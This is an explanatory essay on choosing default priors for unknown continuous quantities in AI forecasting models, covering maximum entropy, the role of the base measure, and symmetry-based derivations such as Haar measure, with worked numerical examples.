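# Default priors for unknown continuous quantities in AI forecasting: maximum entropy and the choice of base measure

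## What a default prior is and why continuous quantities make it difficult

A default prior is a probability distribution that a general rule supplies for an unknown quantity when there is little specific knowledge of it. Statisticians use default priors to begin an analysis before the data arrive. People who forecast the development of artificial intelligence (AI) often need them because the data may not arrive for years. Their models contain numbers that nobody has measured, such as the computing power an AI system would need to gain a certain capability, the rate at which a system fails in use, and the returns to research effort (how much AI software improves with more research). These models can't produce a forecast until someone supplies a distribution for each such number.

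For a short list of possibilities, an obvious rule is to give each one the same probability. But most quantities in a forecasting model can take any value within a range, and for these the same rule gives different answers depending on how the forecaster expresses the quantity.

### What a prior does

A prior is the probability distribution a person holds over an unknown quantity before taking a given piece of evidence into account. Suppose a technician thinks there is a 20% chance that a disk is faulty. She runs a diagnostic that flags 90% of faulty disks and 10% of sound ones, and it flags this disk. Bayes' theorem, the rule for combining a prior with evidence, raises her probability of a fault to 69%. A colleague who started at 50% would end at 90% with the same result. Further independent tests would bring their probabilities closer together, but without any test they would stay at 20%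 and 50%.

Priors that come from a general rule have many names. Irony and Singpurwalla, in a published dialogue with the statistician José Bernardo, listed "conventional", "default", "flat", "formal", "neutral" and "reference" alongside the most common label, "non-informative". That last label is too strong. In *The Selection of Prior Distributions by Formal Rules*, a long review of the rules then available, Kass and Wasserman (1996) assumed that "noninformative" had no unique definition and treated the priors as standards of reference instead.

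Kass and Wasserman thought the established rules for choosing default priors were reasonable with large samples, but they called it dangerous to trust any default solution when the sample is small relative to the number of unknowns. A forecaster with no data is the extreme case. Nothing will correct the default prior before someone reads the forecast, so its assumptions carry through to the forecast, combined with the rest of the model.

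### Equal treatment of a list

The oldest rule is the principle of indifference, which requires a person to give alternatives equal probabilities when they know of no reason to think one more likely than another. If all they know about a die is that it has six faces, each face gets a probability of one sixth. John Maynard Keynes (1921) gave the principle its name in *A Treatise on Probability*, replacing the older "Principle of Non-Sufficient Reason".

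The result depends on how the possibilities are listed. Kass and Wasserman repeat an example from the statistician Glenn Shafer about life near the star Sirius. If the two possibilities are "life" and "no life", the principle gives life a probability of one half. Someone with the same information might instead list life, planets without life, and no planets, and the principle would then give life a probability of one third.

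Kass and Wasserman did not think this was a serious problem in practice, because scientists use their judgment to pick a level of detail that suits the question. That seems right for dice and for many scientific problems, but a person still has to choose the list before the rule can be applied.

A second rule starts from a measure of how spread out a distribution is. For a discrete list, Shannon entropy (after Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory) is

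H = −Σ p log p

where the sum runs over the items on the list and p is the probability of each. With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads 90% of the time has 0.47 bits, and a coin with two heads has none. For a list of n items the entropy is greatest, at log n, when all the probabilities are equal. So a person who knows nothing beyond the list, and who picks the distribution with the highest entropy, arrives at the same answer as with the principle of indifference.

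The maximum entropy prior also depends on how the possibilities are listed. Equal probabilities give an entropy of 1 bit on the two-item list for Sirius and 1.58 bits on the three-item list. Each is the highest entropy its list allows, and comparing the two figures gives no reason to choose one list over the other.

The physicist Edwin Jaynes was the main developer of maximum entropy as a rule for choosing priors. In *Prior Probabilities* (1968), he reported that in several years of routine use in physics and engineering, he had yet to find a discrete case where the rule failed to give a useful and sensible result. He suggested it might be the final solution for discrete priors. He made no such claim for continuous quantities, because the results there appeared to depend on the choice of variable.

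### Density and the change of variables

The values of a continuous quantity can't be counted. There are infinitely many between 1 and 100, and a distribution that spreads over all of them gives each one a probability of zero. We instead assign probability to ranges of values, using a density, which is probability per unit of the quantity.

Take a parcel that will arrive at some time in the next 10 hours, with every hour equally likely. The density is 0.1 per hour, so a two-hour window has a probability of 0.2. In minutes the density is 1/600 per minute, and the same window, now 120 minutes long, still has a probability of 0.2. The density changed with the unit and the probability did not. (A density can also exceed 1, which no probability can: a quantity that is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 0.5 has a density of 2.)

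The general rule for moving from one variable to another follows from the requirement that a narrow slice of values keep its probability whatever the label on the axis. If p(x) is the density in x, and y is another way of expressing the same quantity, then the density in y is

q(y) = p(x) · |dx/dy|

The factor |dx/dy| is the size of the change in x per unit of a small change in y. When converting hours to minutes, this factor is constant, so a flat density stays flat. If y is the logarithm, square or reciprocal of x, the factor varies, so a density that is flat in x is not flat in y.

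### An unknown number between 1 and 100

Suppose a forecaster knows only that a quantity x lies between 1 and 100. What is the chance that x is below 10?

One way to apply the principle of indifference is to treat intervals of equal length as equally likely, so that 20 to 30 gets the same probability as 70 to 80. This is the uniform prior. Its density is 1/99 everywhere in the range, so the interval from 1 to 10, which is 9 units long, has probability 9/99, or about 9%.

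The other way is to give equal probability to ranges that span the same ratio. This is the log-uniform prior. The ranges 1 to 10 and 10 to 100 each span a factor of ten, so a quantity between 1 and 100 has a 50% chance of being below 10.

Could a cautious forecaster avoid the choice by asking for a distribution that is flat in both senses? The change-of-variables rule excludes it. Let y be the base-10 logarithm of x, so that y runs from 0 to 2. Then

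dx/dy = x · ln 10 ≈ 2.303x

where ln is the natural logarithm. Put the uniform density into the rule and the density in y is

q(y) = (1/99) · 2.303x ≈ 0.0233x

At the bottom of the range, where x is 1, this is 0.023. At the top it is 2.33, a hundred times as much. A forecaster who spreads probability evenly over x has therefore piled it up heavily at the high end of log x. In the other direction, a density of 1/2 for every value of y becomes

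p(x) = (1/2) · dy/dx = 1/(2 · 2.303x) ≈ 0.217/x

which falls by a factor of 100 between x = 1 and x = 100. To be flat in both variables a distribution would need dx/dy to be constant, and it grows in proportion to x.

Many scientists use "logarithmic prior" to mean a density proportional to 1/x. *Quantified naturalness from Bayesian statistics* (2012) explains that the name comes from the identity dx/x = d(log x), so equal steps in log x receive equal weight.

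A third option is to spread probability evenly over 1/x, as a forecaster might who thinks in hours per task rather than tasks per hour. The three choices give very different distributions for the same unknown quantity.

| Flat in | Chance that x is below 10 | Chance that x is above 50 | Median of x | Mean of x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x (uniform) | 9% | 51% | 50.5 | 50.5 |
| log x (log-uniform) | 50% | 15% | 10 | 21.5 |
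| 1/x | 91% | 1% | 2.0 | 4.7 |

All three rows use the same range and no evidence, but someone who saw only the first column might think they came from three experts with strong, conflicting views.

### Is one variable the right one?

Keynes illustrated the difficulty with an example from Johannes von Kries, in which a substance's specific volume (volume per unit of mass) lies somewhere between 1 and 3. If equal ranges of specific volume are equally likely, it is as likely to lie between 1 and 2 as between 2 and 3. But physical density is the reciprocal of specific volume, so it must lie between 1/3 and 1. If equal ranges of density are equally likely instead, the specific volume is as likely to lie between 1 and 1.5 as between 1.5 and 3. The chance that it is below 2 is one half under the first assumption and three quarters under the second. Keynes added that, by choosing other functions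 of the specific volume, one could make the two parts of any division of the range equally probable.

*Three Lectures on Probability and Statistics* (2016) questions why θ should get the flat density, since someone with only a vague idea of θ also has only a vague idea of 1/θ and log θ. *The Bayesian Way* (2025) uses the example of an unknown probability, which an analyst can also express as log-odds (the logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure). A prior that is flat in the probability is not flat in the log-odds, and the book concludes that this casts doubt on the idea of a prior that is uninformative for every purpose.

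One reply, which Keynes attributes to A. Nitsche (1892), is to count the smallest intervals that anyone can physically distinguish and give each the same probability. This would turn the continuous problem back into a list. Keynes objected that a person who does not know how many distinguishable intervals there are is no better off than before, and that a person who does know has perhaps only acquired one more scale of measurement, as conventional as volume or density. The first objection applies to most forecasting problems as they stand. The second is less decisive, because a scale based on the limits of observation has at least some justification that an arbitrary scale lacks.

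Scientists often choose a prior by a rule of thumb. *Bayesian analysis of multiple direct detection experiments* (2013), a physics paper, recommends the uniform prior when the general order of magnitude of a parameter (its size to within a factor of ten or so) is known, and the log-uniform prior when it is not. By that test, the number between 1 and 100 would probably get the log-uniform prior. The advice is sensible, but it depends on which kind of ignorance one has, and it does not follow from the principle of indifference, which would justify either prior.

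For some questions, the choice of prior barely matters. The mathematician Henri Poincaré showed that for a wheel with many narrow compartments, alternately black and white, almost any smooth distribution over where it stops gives black and white nearly equal chances. Similarly, in the toy case, the chance that the first decimal digit of x is even is 50% under the uniform prior and 50.5% under the log-uniform one. But forecasters usually ask whether a quantity falls below some threshold, and for that question the two priors gave 9% and 50%.

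### The base measure

The two answers differ in their base measure, the weighting of possible values that the forecaster treats as even before adding any knowledge. On a discrete list, the usual base measure is counting measure, which gives every item the same weight. The uniform prior on x is even with respect to ordinary length along the x axis (Lebesgue measure), which gives the interval from 1 to 10 a weight of 9 and the interval from 10 to 100 a weight of 90. The log-uniform prior is even with respect to length along a log x axis, which gives the two intervals equal weight.

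Maximizing entropy does not by itself determine a default prior for a continuous quantity, because calculating the entropy requires a base measure. When a forecaster knows only the range, the distribution with the highest entropy is the base measure, scaled so that the total probability is 1. After setting out the mathematics, Jaynes asked "what determines the proper measure m(x)?", where m(x) is the base measure, and he considered the lack of an answer to be the method's shortcoming up to then.

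He believed that a principle could often supply the answer. He started from the premise that two people with the same prior information should assign the same prior probabilities, and he had little patience with Leonard Savage's subjectivist school, which lets each person hold a different prior. The geophysicist Harold Jeffreys, whose rules for priors are the ancestors of most later ones, moved away from the view that the same information should lead to the same probabilities. As Kass and Wasserman document, he wrote in 1931 that a given body of data gives a proposition only one probability. By 1955 he allowed that many methods might prove equally good, in which case scientists could choose one by international agreement, as they had with units of measurement.

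The question for AI forecasting is whether a principle determines the base measure for the quantities in its models or the forecaster has to choose it. Two forecasters with the same information might report probabilities of 9% and 50%. If a principle determines the base measure, at least one of them has made an error that the other could point out. Otherwise, both may have reasoned correctly from different base measures, and a reader can't interpret either percentage without knowing which base measure the forecaster used.

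## How maximum entropy selects a distribution, and what justifies the rule

Most forecasters know a little more than a range, perhaps an average from past cases. Among the distributions that fit this knowledge, maximum entropy selects the one most spread out relative to the base measure.

### Turning knowledge into constraints

The forecaster starts by stating what they know as what Jaynes called testable information, meaning that some procedure can settle whether any proposed distribution agrees with it. "The quantity is below 6" is testable. So is "there is at least a 90% probability that the quantity is above 10", although Jaynes thought it less clear how that could lead to a unique prior. His example of information too vague to use is that a man named Jones was very pleased at the suggestion that the quantity might exceed 100. Jones may be a shrewd judge, but no procedure can settle whether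 a distribution agrees with his reaction.

The usual constraint is an expected value, meaning an average weighted by probability. Suppose we know only that the expected value of a die throw is 3.8, compared with 3.5 for a fair die. Many sets of six probabilities satisfy this constraint. One puts 80% on a four and 20% on a three, which would be strange to believe on so little information. The set with the highest entropy rises gradually from 13% for a one to 21% for a six, with each probability about 1.11 times the one before.

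### Entropy for a continuous quantity

Claude Shannon extended his entropy formula to continuous quantities by replacing the sum with an integral:

H = −∫ p(x) log p(x) dx

Jaynes objected that this formula was not the result of any derivation. Its value depends on the unit. For a parcel that is equally likely to arrive at any time in the next 10 hours, the formula gives 2.30 in hours, 6.40 in minutes and −0.88 in days. (These figures are in nats, the unit of entropy when the logarithms are natural.)

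Changing the unit from hours to minutes adds the same amount to the entropy of every distribution, so the forecaster would still choose the same one. But changing the variable from x to log x can change which distribution has the higher entropy. For a number x between 1 and 100, the uniform prior has an entropy of 4.60 nats and the log-uniform prior 3.83 when the forecaster integrates over x. Integrating over log₁₀ x instead gives 0.11 nats for the uniform prior and 0.69 for the log-uniform prior.

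Jaynes went back to the discrete formula, which he considered sound, and took its limit. Place n points along the axis, not necessarily at equal distances, and let n grow. Let m(x) be the proportion of the points per unit of x, so that a narrow slice of width dx contains n·m(x)·dx of them. The slice has probability p(x)·dx, so each point in it receives p(x)/(n·m(x)). Putting these probabilities into the discrete formula gives

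H = log n − ∫ p(x) log [p(x)/m(x)] dx

The term log n grows without limit, but it is the same for every distribution and can't affect the choice between them. Jaynes dropped it and kept the remainder, the relative entropy:

H(p relative to m) = −∫ p(x) log [p(x)/m(x)] dx

Here m(x) is the base measure. Changing variables multiplies p and m by the same factor, so their ratio does not change. For the number between 1 and 100, with the log-uniform prior as the base measure, the uniform prior has a relative entropy of −0.58 nats whether it is calculated over the number or its logarithm.

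Without its minus sign, relative entropy is the Kullback-Leibler divergence of p from m:

D(p‖m) = ∫ p(x) log [p(x)/m(x)] dx

Maximizing entropy relative to m is the same as minimizing divergence from m. If p and m are both probability distributions, the divergence is zero when they are identical and positive otherwise, so a forecaster who knows only a range ends up with the base measure m.

Suppose the forecaster also knows the expected values of some functions f₁(x), f₂(x) and so on. The solution, if there is one, is

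p(x) = m(x) · exp[λ₁f₁(x) + λ₂f₂(x) + …] / Z

The forecaster sets the multipliers λ so that the expected values match the specified values, and Z makes the total probability 1. For the die, the only function is x itself, m gives each face the same weight, and λ is about 0.104.

Textbooks usually derive this form by constrained optimisation. Strimmer (2026), in *From Physics to Statistics*, shows that simpler algebra is enough. Let p have the form above, and let q be any other distribution that satisfies the same constraints. The logarithm of p/m is a constant plus multiples of the functions f, so its expected value is the same under q as under p. It follows that

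H(q relative to m) = H(p relative to m) − D(q‖p)

The divergence of q from p is positive, so q always has the lower entropy.

Jaynes pointed out that this solution saves the forecaster from checking whether the facts overlap. A redundant constraint gets a multiplier of zero and drops out. If the constraints contradict each other, the equations have no solution.

### A waiting time with a mean of 10 years

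Suppose a forecaster believes the expected wait for some event is 10 years and otherwise knows only that the wait is positive.

With a base measure that is flat in years, m(x) is constant and the solution is proportional to exp(λx). A mean of 10 requires λ = −1/10. This is the exponential distribution:

p(x) = (1/10) · e^(−x/10)

The chance of waiting more than 30 years is e⁻³, or 5%.

Another forecaster might use a base measure that is flat in the square root of the wait. By the change-of-variables rule, m(x) is then proportional to 1/√x, and the solution is proportional to e^(−x/20)/√x. The mean is still 10 years, but the chance of waiting more than 30 years is now 8%. The chance that the event happens within a year rises from 10% to 25%.

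A base measure that is flat in log x, written dx/x, gives no distribution. The solution would have to be proportional to e^(λx)/x, and the area under that curve near zero is infinite for every λ. Strimmer notes in general terms that some combinations of base measure and constraint have this defect. Here the entropy has no maximum, because the forecaster can always raise it by spreading more probability over ever shorter waits (a day, a second, a microsecond) while keeping the mean at 10 years.

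Maximum entropy with a fixed mean fails under dx/x because this measure has an infinite total over short waits, which the mean barely constrains. Its total over long waits is also infinite, but that alone would not cause the failure, because the mean does constrain long waits. The measure that is flat in years also has an infinite total over long waits when there is no upper limit, and it still gives a good answer.

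Setting a minimum wait makes the base measure dx/x usable, but the forecast then depends heavily on that minimum. All the distributions in this table have a mean of 10 years.

| Base measure | Chance of less than 1 year | Median wait | Chance of more than 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat in x | 10% | 6.9 years | 5.0% |
| Flat in √x | 25% | 4.5 years | 8.3% |
| Flat in log x, minimum wait of one day | 59% | 0.4 years | 9.1% |
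| Flat in log x, minimum wait of one year | 0% | 4.6 years | 7.5% |

A forecaster who wants the log-uniform starting point therefore needs a defensible minimum, and should report it along with the result.

### Counting the ways a distribution can arise

Jaynes justified choosing the distribution with the highest entropy by arguing that it can come about in the greatest number of ways. Korbel (2026), in *Foundations of entropy in complex systems*, illustrates the idea with five throws of a die that add up to 19, an average of 3.8. The results 6, 5, 4, 3 and 1 can occur in 120 different orders, while four fours and a three can occur in only 5. If every order is equally likely, the first set of results is 24 times as probable as the second.

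The difference grows very quickly with the number of throws. With 50 throws in the same proportions, the mixed result is about 5 × 10²¹ times as probable. In general, if n throws produce n₁ ones, n₂ twos and so on, the number of possible orders is

W = n! / (n₁! · n₂! · …)

As n grows, (log W)/n approaches the Shannon entropy of the frequencies, so among all the frequencies with the right average, those with the highest entropy can arise in by far the most ways.

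This argument assumes the base measure when it treats every order as equally likely. Strimmer states that ordinary entropy requires each face to have the same starting probability. If the starting probabilities are unequal, the same calculation leads to relative entropy, with those probabilities as the base. For a waiting time, the forecaster first has to divide the axis into cells that can be counted. Equal weights on cells one year wide lead to the exponential distribution and its 5% tail, and equal weights on cells of equal width in √x lead to the 8% tail. The counting argument gives no reason to prefer either set of cells.

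It also assumes independent draws. Korbel analyzes systems where the number of arrangements follows a different formula, such as urns where each draw changes the odds of the next. In these systems, maximizing the number of arrangements means maximizing a different entropy.

Jaynes claimed that if the forecaster has included every constraint that really operates in an experiment, the maximum entropy distribution is by far the most likely result. He did not think the method could guarantee a correct prediction, and he regarded its failures as useful. By 1900, physicists knew that Josiah Willard Gibbs's version of the method gave wrong values for heat capacities. The missing constraint turned out to be that energy comes in discrete levels, one of the starting points of quantum theory. Physicists could repeat their measurements and notice that the predictions kept failing, but someone forecasting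 a one-off event won't get that warning before people have used the forecast.

### The Shore and Johnson axioms

In 1980 John Shore and Rodney Johnson offered a justification that needs no imaginary repetitions. They considered methods for revising a starting distribution when new constraints arrive, and set out four conditions that a consistent method should meet:

- The method gives a single answer.
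- The answer does not depend on which variable the forecaster uses to express the quantity.
- If there is separate information about two independent systems, it makes no difference whether the forecaster treats them one at a time or together.
- If there is information about a separate subset of the possible values, it makes no difference whether the forecaster treats the subset alone or as part of the whole.

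Shore and Johnson concluded that only minimizing divergence from a given starting distribution satisfies all four axioms. As *q-Exponential Random Graphs* (2026) points out, they introduced maximum entropy as the special case in which the starting distribution is uniform. The axioms therefore concern how to update a starting distribution and do not determine which one to use.

Caticha (2000), in *Maximum Entropy, Fluctuations and Priors*, uses a similar set of axioms to show where the base measure m(x) comes from. The requirement that the choice of variable should not matter introduces the ratio p(x)/m(x), but m(x) can still be any measure. Caticha then adds the axiom that nobody should change their mind without new information, which makes m(x) the distribution the person already held.

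Uffink (1995), in *Can the maximum entropy principle be explained as a consistency requirement?*, challenged the claim that the axioms single out one rule. Shore and Johnson had made a hidden assumption. When a forecaster has separate information about two parts of one system, they took it that the resulting joint distribution must treat the parts as independent, even if the forecaster does not know that they are. Without that assumption, the axioms allow a whole family of rules. *Maximum Entropy Principle in statistical inference* (2018) gives Uffink's theorem for a discrete list: the forecaster may maximize

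(Σ p^q)^(1/(1−q))

for any positive q. Shannon entropy corresponds to the limit as q approaches 1.

The value of q can greatly change the probability of unlikely outcomes. With q = 3/4, the 10-year mean and a base measure flat in years, the continuous version of the rule gives a 6.4% chance of waiting more than 30 years, close to the exponential's 5.0%. But it gives a 0.46% chance of waiting more than 100 years, about a hundred times the exponential's 0.0045%.

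Defenders of Shannon entropy can make the answer unique again by stating the independence assumption explicitly. Caticha includes it as an axiom, arguing that a method should not introduce correlations without evidence for them. Paris (1998), in *Common sense and maximum entropy*, goes further and argues that a single common-sense principle is enough to characterise the rule within a rather narrow setting. The independence assumption seems sensible for two unrelated quantities, but it would be a poor default for two delays that might both come from the same supplier. A forecaster who suspects such a link should add it as a constraint.

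### A guarantee against the worst case

A different defence treats forecasting as a game. The forecaster announces a distribution q, the outcome x occurs, and the forecaster receives a penalty of −log q(x). This penalty, called the logarithmic loss, is one of several ways to score a forecast, and it is smaller when the forecaster gave the outcome a higher probability or density. The forecaster knows that the true distribution satisfies certain constraints and wants to minimise the expected penalty in the worst case.

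For the waiting time with a mean of 10 years, the argument goes as follows:

1. A forecaster who announces the exponential distribution pays ln 10 + x/10 when the wait turns out to be x years.
2. The expected value of x is 10 under every distribution that satisfies the constraint, so the expected penalty is always ln 10 + 1, or 3.30 nats.
3. For any true distribution, the expected penalty is lowest when the forecaster announces that distribution. If the truth is exponential, every other announcement therefore has an expected penalty above 3.30.
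4. Every other announcement thus has a worst case above 3.30, and the exponential is the safest choice.

The same reasoning works whenever the constraints are expected values and a maximum entropy distribution exists. Flemming Topsøe published the connection in 1979. Grünwald and Dawid thought it had attracted too little attention, and they extended it to other penalties in *Game theory, maximum entropy, minimum discrepancy and robust Bayesian decision theory* (2004).

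The penalty depends on the base measure. The figure of 3.30 assumes that q is a density per year. On that scale, the distribution from the √x base measure has a worst-case expected penalty of 3.72. If the penalty instead uses density per unit of √x, that distribution guarantees an expected penalty of 1.88. The exponential's expected penalty then has no upper limit, because its density on the √x scale falls to zero as the wait approaches zero. Grünwald and Dawid make the general point that changing the base measure changes the whole decision problem.

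Switching from years to √x does not change which of two announced forecasts does better on a given outcome, because both penalties change by the same amount. It does affect which outcomes count as the worst ones, and the guarantee depends on that.

Grünwald and Dawid were neutral on whether people should use maximum entropy, and they warned that all worst-case methods have problems. The guarantee is also specific to logarithmic loss, which suits data compression and some kinds of repeated betting. Other loss functions lead to other measures of uncertainty. If the forecaster must give a single number and the loss is the squared error, for example, the measure is the variance.

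### Conflicts with Bayes' theorem

A forecaster might use maximum entropy to choose a prior and Bayes' theorem to revise it. Several critics have argued that the two methods are incompatible.

Kenneth Friedman and Abner Shimony raised the problem in 1971. A die illustrates their argument. Before learning anything about the die, a person who follows maximum entropy gives each face a probability of one sixth, so the probability of a three or a four is one third. She expects to learn the mean value of a throw later. If the mean is 3.8, maximum entropy will give a three or a four a probability of 32.9%, and if it is 4.5, a probability of 28.0%. This probability never exceeds one third, and it equals one third only when the mean is 3.5.

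Under the ordinary rules of probability, her current figure must be the average of the figures she might hold later. That average can be one third only if every possible figure is one third. She would therefore already have to be certain that the expected value is 3.5, although she is supposed to know nothing about it.

Jaynes replied in 1978 that Bayes' theorem applies to events, such as the average of 50 observed throws. "The expected value is 3.8" describes a probability distribution, so a person can use it as a constraint but can't condition on it. This reply removes the formal contradiction but is less helpful to a forecaster whose information is an observed average.

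Uffink (1996), in *The constraint rule of the maximum entropy principle*, examined the usual practical case, in which people have data and need a further rule to turn the data into constraints. The usual rule sets the expected value equal to the observed average, but others are possible. Uffink finds Jaynes's argument for the usual rule unsatisfactory and shows that whether maximum entropy conflicts with Bayes' theorem at all depends crucially on the choice of rule. In the waiting-time example, if "a mean of 10 years" comes from three past cases, it would be a mistake to treat 10 as the exact expected value. The forecaster could instead apply Bayes' theorem to the three cases.

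Teddy Seidenfeld raised a related objection in the 1980s, which *Maximum Probability Theorem* (Marvasti, Marvasti and colleagues, 2019) summarizes. Choosing a maximum entropy prior and then updating on an observation can give a different answer from including the observation among the constraints at the start. Suppose the expected value of a die is 3.5, and someone then reports that the throw was odd. Maximizing entropy with only the first fact gives all six faces equal probability, and updating by Bayes' theorem then gives one third each to one, three and five. Maximizing entropy with both facts as constraints gives them 22%, 32% and 47%.

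One answer is that the second calculation uses an outdated fact. The expected value was 3.5 before the report. Once the person knows that the throw was odd, it is 3, unless they have a separate reason to keep it at 3.5. If they start from equal probabilities and add only the constraint that the throw was odd, minimum divergence gives each odd number a probability of one third, as Bayes' theorem does. Toda (2011) derives both methods from the same axioms in *Unification of Maximum Entropy and Bayesian Inference via Plausible Reasoning*. Even so, Grünwald and Dawid accepted that the incompatibility was a real difficulty and that it carried over to their generalised version. Forecasters have to check for themselves which constraints still hold, because the method has no test for outdated ones.

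Some disputed cases involve information that Bayes' theorem can't use directly. In an example from Bas van Fraassen, a lost soldier called Judy Benjamin thinks she is equally likely to be in red or blue territory. Red territory has two areas, which she also considers equally likely. A radio message tells her that, if she is in red territory, the chance that she is in the first area is three quarters. Minimum divergence raises her probability of being in blue territory from 50% to 53%. Many people think the message shouldn't change that probability. Lukits defends the increase, arguing that an intuitive approach to the case supports it and that the critics misapply assumptions about independence.

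### The charge of circularity

Kass and Wasserman made a more basic criticism that applies to continuous quantities. As Marvasti and colleagues relate it, choosing a base measure is much the same problem as choosing a prior, so using a base measure to find a prior is circular.

If a forecaster knows only a range, the entropy calculation adds nothing, so the charge is correct. The calculation contributes more when the constraints are informative. In the waiting-time example, switching from a base measure flat in x to one flat in √x raised the chance of waiting more than 30 years only from 5% to 8%. But the choice of base measure mattered much more at short waits, and with dx/x the constraint was not enough to produce a distribution.

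Caticha conceded that "subjectivity has not been eliminated" and said the method is objective in how it processes information, not in the starting probabilities. Jaynes wanted the starting probabilities to be objective too, so he looked for the base measure by asking which changes to a problem leave it essentially the same.

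## Deriving a base measure from symmetry

Jaynes started from the premise that two problems with the same prior information should have the same prior. This is useful when a forecaster can name a change, such as a new unit or a new starting point for measurement, that turns the problem into another one about which they know exactly as much. The prior must then have the same formula before and after the change. The density must also follow the change-of-variables rule, and for some changes only one formula meets both requirements.

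Jaynes distinguished this kind of argument, called an invariance argument, from the principle of indifference, which compares events within one problem and relies on intuition to judge them alike. His method compares whole problems, and he thought that stating a problem carefully enough would settle which others are equivalent to it.

### Relabelling a list

Suppose two people number the same possibilities in different orders, and neither knows anything that separates one possibility from another. They have the same problem, so both assign probability p₁ to their number 1, p₂ to their number 2, and so on. If the first person's number 1 is the second person's number 2, they have the same information about that possibility and must agree on its probability, so p₁ equals p₂. The same reasoning applies to every other pair, so all the probabilities are equal and the base measure is counting measure.

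The argument works only if the relabelling leaves the problem unchanged. Kass and Wasserman describe a die viewed from an angle, so that one or two side faces are visible as well as the top. An observer records the top face and whether the visible side spots add up to less than, exactly or more than its value. There are 14 possible records. Only one has a one on top, because the sides then always add up to more, but three have a six on top. Giving the 14 records equal probabilities would make the probability of a one 7% and that of a six 21%.

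If someone knows nothing that distinguishes the six faces, swapping the faces' labels leaves their problem unchanged. Swapping the labels of the 14 records does change it, because one record covers every view of a one and another covers only the views where a six is exactly matched by its sides. Symmetry therefore supports a probability of 1/6 for each face, but not 1/14 for each record.

### Shifting the starting point

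For a continuous quantity, Kass and Wasserman imagine two statisticians. The first records a measurement X that follows a bell curve of known width around an unknown centre θ. The second records X + a, where a is a constant, as if their ruler started at a different point. The second statistician's unknown centre is therefore φ = θ + a. Let f be the first statistician's prior density for θ and g the second's for φ.

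1. The two centres are the same quantity with different labels, and a shift does not stretch the axis, so f(θ) = g(θ + a).
2. Both statisticians have a bell curve of the same width with an unknown centre, and neither knows anything more. By Jaynes's premise they use the same formula, so g = f.
3. Together these give f(θ) = f(θ + a), and this must hold for every a.
4. Setting θ to zero gives f(a) = f(0) for every a.

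The density is constant, so the base measure is Lebesgue measure. The constant's value is undetermined, but it cancels when the forecaster scales the total probability to 1.

The same steps apply to any distribution whose shape stays the same as its centre moves, not just the bell curve. Statisticians call a quantity like θ a location parameter.

### Changing the unit

Jaynes illustrates a change of unit with a process in which events, such as machine failures, happen at random at an unknown average rate λ. Two observers watch the same events with clocks that run at different speeds. When the second clock shows t′, the first shows t = qt′.

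1. Both observers expect the same number of events, so λt = λ′t′, and the second observer's rate is λ′ = qλ.
2. A narrow range of rates must have the same probability under either label, so f(λ) = q · g(qλ).
3. Neither observer has any idea of the absolute time scale of the process. Their information is the same, so g = f.
4. It follows that f(λ) = q · f(qλ) for every q.
5. Setting λ to 1 gives f(q) = f(1)/q.

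The density is proportional to 1/λ, so the base measure is dλ/λ. To see why, suppose q = 10. A rate between 1 and 10 for the first observer is between 10 and 100 for the second, so the first observer's weight for 1 to 10 must equal the second's weight for 10 to 100. Both observers use the same formula, so the first also gives 10 to 100 that weight. The same argument with other values of q shows that ranges with the same ratio between their endpoints get equal weight.

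The same steps apply to lengths, masses or any other quantity where changing the unit doesn't change the problem. In *Measurement Invariance, Entropy, and Probability*, Frank and Smith (2010) compare measuring objects in an office with measuring distances to galaxies. A ruler works in the office, but nobody could tell whether a galaxy had moved one ruler length further away. At that distance people can only measure ratios, such as one galaxy being twice as far away as another.

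The measure dx/x also stays the same when the forecaster replaces x by a power of x. If y = xᵐ, then dy/y = m · dx/x, and the constant m makes no difference. A forecaster who thinks in hours per task therefore gets the same base measure as one who thinks in tasks per hour. Jeffreys gave this invariance under powers as his chief reason for the rule.

Step 3 of the derivation is the most open to challenge in a real forecast. An engineer who records failures per hour knows how long an hour is, and probably has some idea of how often machines fail. If the clock ran a million times faster, the numbers would look absurd to her. Jaynes accepted this, writing that if a change of scale makes the problem appear in any way different, the person must have had some knowledge of the absolute scale. The derivation describes a person without that knowledge, so the engineer has to add hers afterwards.

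The argument also requires the two weightings to be equal. Kass and Wasserman note that requiring them only to be proportional allows a much larger class of measures. In the clock example, any power of λ would satisfy this weaker requirement.

### Haar measure

These derivations are cases of one mathematical result. In each, the allowed changes form a group, meaning that one allowed change followed by another is also allowed, and every change can be undone. Haar measure, which Alfréd Haar introduced in 1933, is a weighting that stays the same under every change in the group. One exists for a very wide class of groups, and it is unique apart from a constant factor. *The Haar measure in solid mechanics* (2024) gives Lebesgue measure as the simplest example.

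| Change that leaves the problem the same | Base measure | Total weight |
|---|---|---|
| Relabelling a list of n items | Counting measure | n |
| Rotating a direction | Angle | 360 degrees |
| Shifting the starting point | dx | Infinite |
| Changing the unit | dx/x | Infinite |

Jaynes also used the method to derive a prior for an unknown probability of success. Jaeger gives a separate justification for this prior in *A Representation Theorem and Applications to Measure Selection and Noninformative Priors*.

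With two unknown quantities, the order of the changes can matter. Converting Celsius to Fahrenheit means multiplying by 1.8 and then adding 32, and reversing the order gives a different number. Groups of this kind can have different left and right Haar measures. For a bell curve with unknown centre μ and width σ, the left measure has a density proportional to 1/σ² and the right measure has one proportional to 1/σ.

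Converting the units of the data leads to the left measure. The conversion multiplies both the centre and the width by a, so a small patch of (μ, σ) values grows in area by a², and the density must fall as 1/σ². Jaynes instead shifted the centre by b without multiplying it, and multiplied only the width and the deviations from the centre by a. The patch's area then grows by a factor of a, so he arrived at a density that falls as 1/σ.

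Most statisticians prefer the right measure, which *No-prior Bayes reIMagined* (2025) describes as the standard and "broadly agreed upon" choice for models with this kind of symmetry. Each pair (μ, σ) corresponds to the change that turns a reference bell curve into the curve with centre μ and width σ. One reason to prefer the right measure, given by C. Villegas, is that only this measure gives a prior that does not depend on which reference curve one picks.

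Bolik and Hofmann (2024) give another reason to use the right-invariant measure in *Optimality of Right-Invariant Priors*. They prove that, under certain conditions, it leads to the forecast of new data with the smallest worst-case expected loss, under the same logarithmic loss used in the game-theoretic defence of maximum entropy. For example, suppose someone sees one measurement from a bell curve with an unknown centre and a known standard deviation of 1, and has to predict the next. With a flat prior on the centre, the forecast is a bell curve around the measurement with a variance of 2. Wherever the centre is, this forecast does worse than the true curve by 0.35 nats on average, while a forecast that treats the measurement as the exact centre does worse by 0.5 nats.

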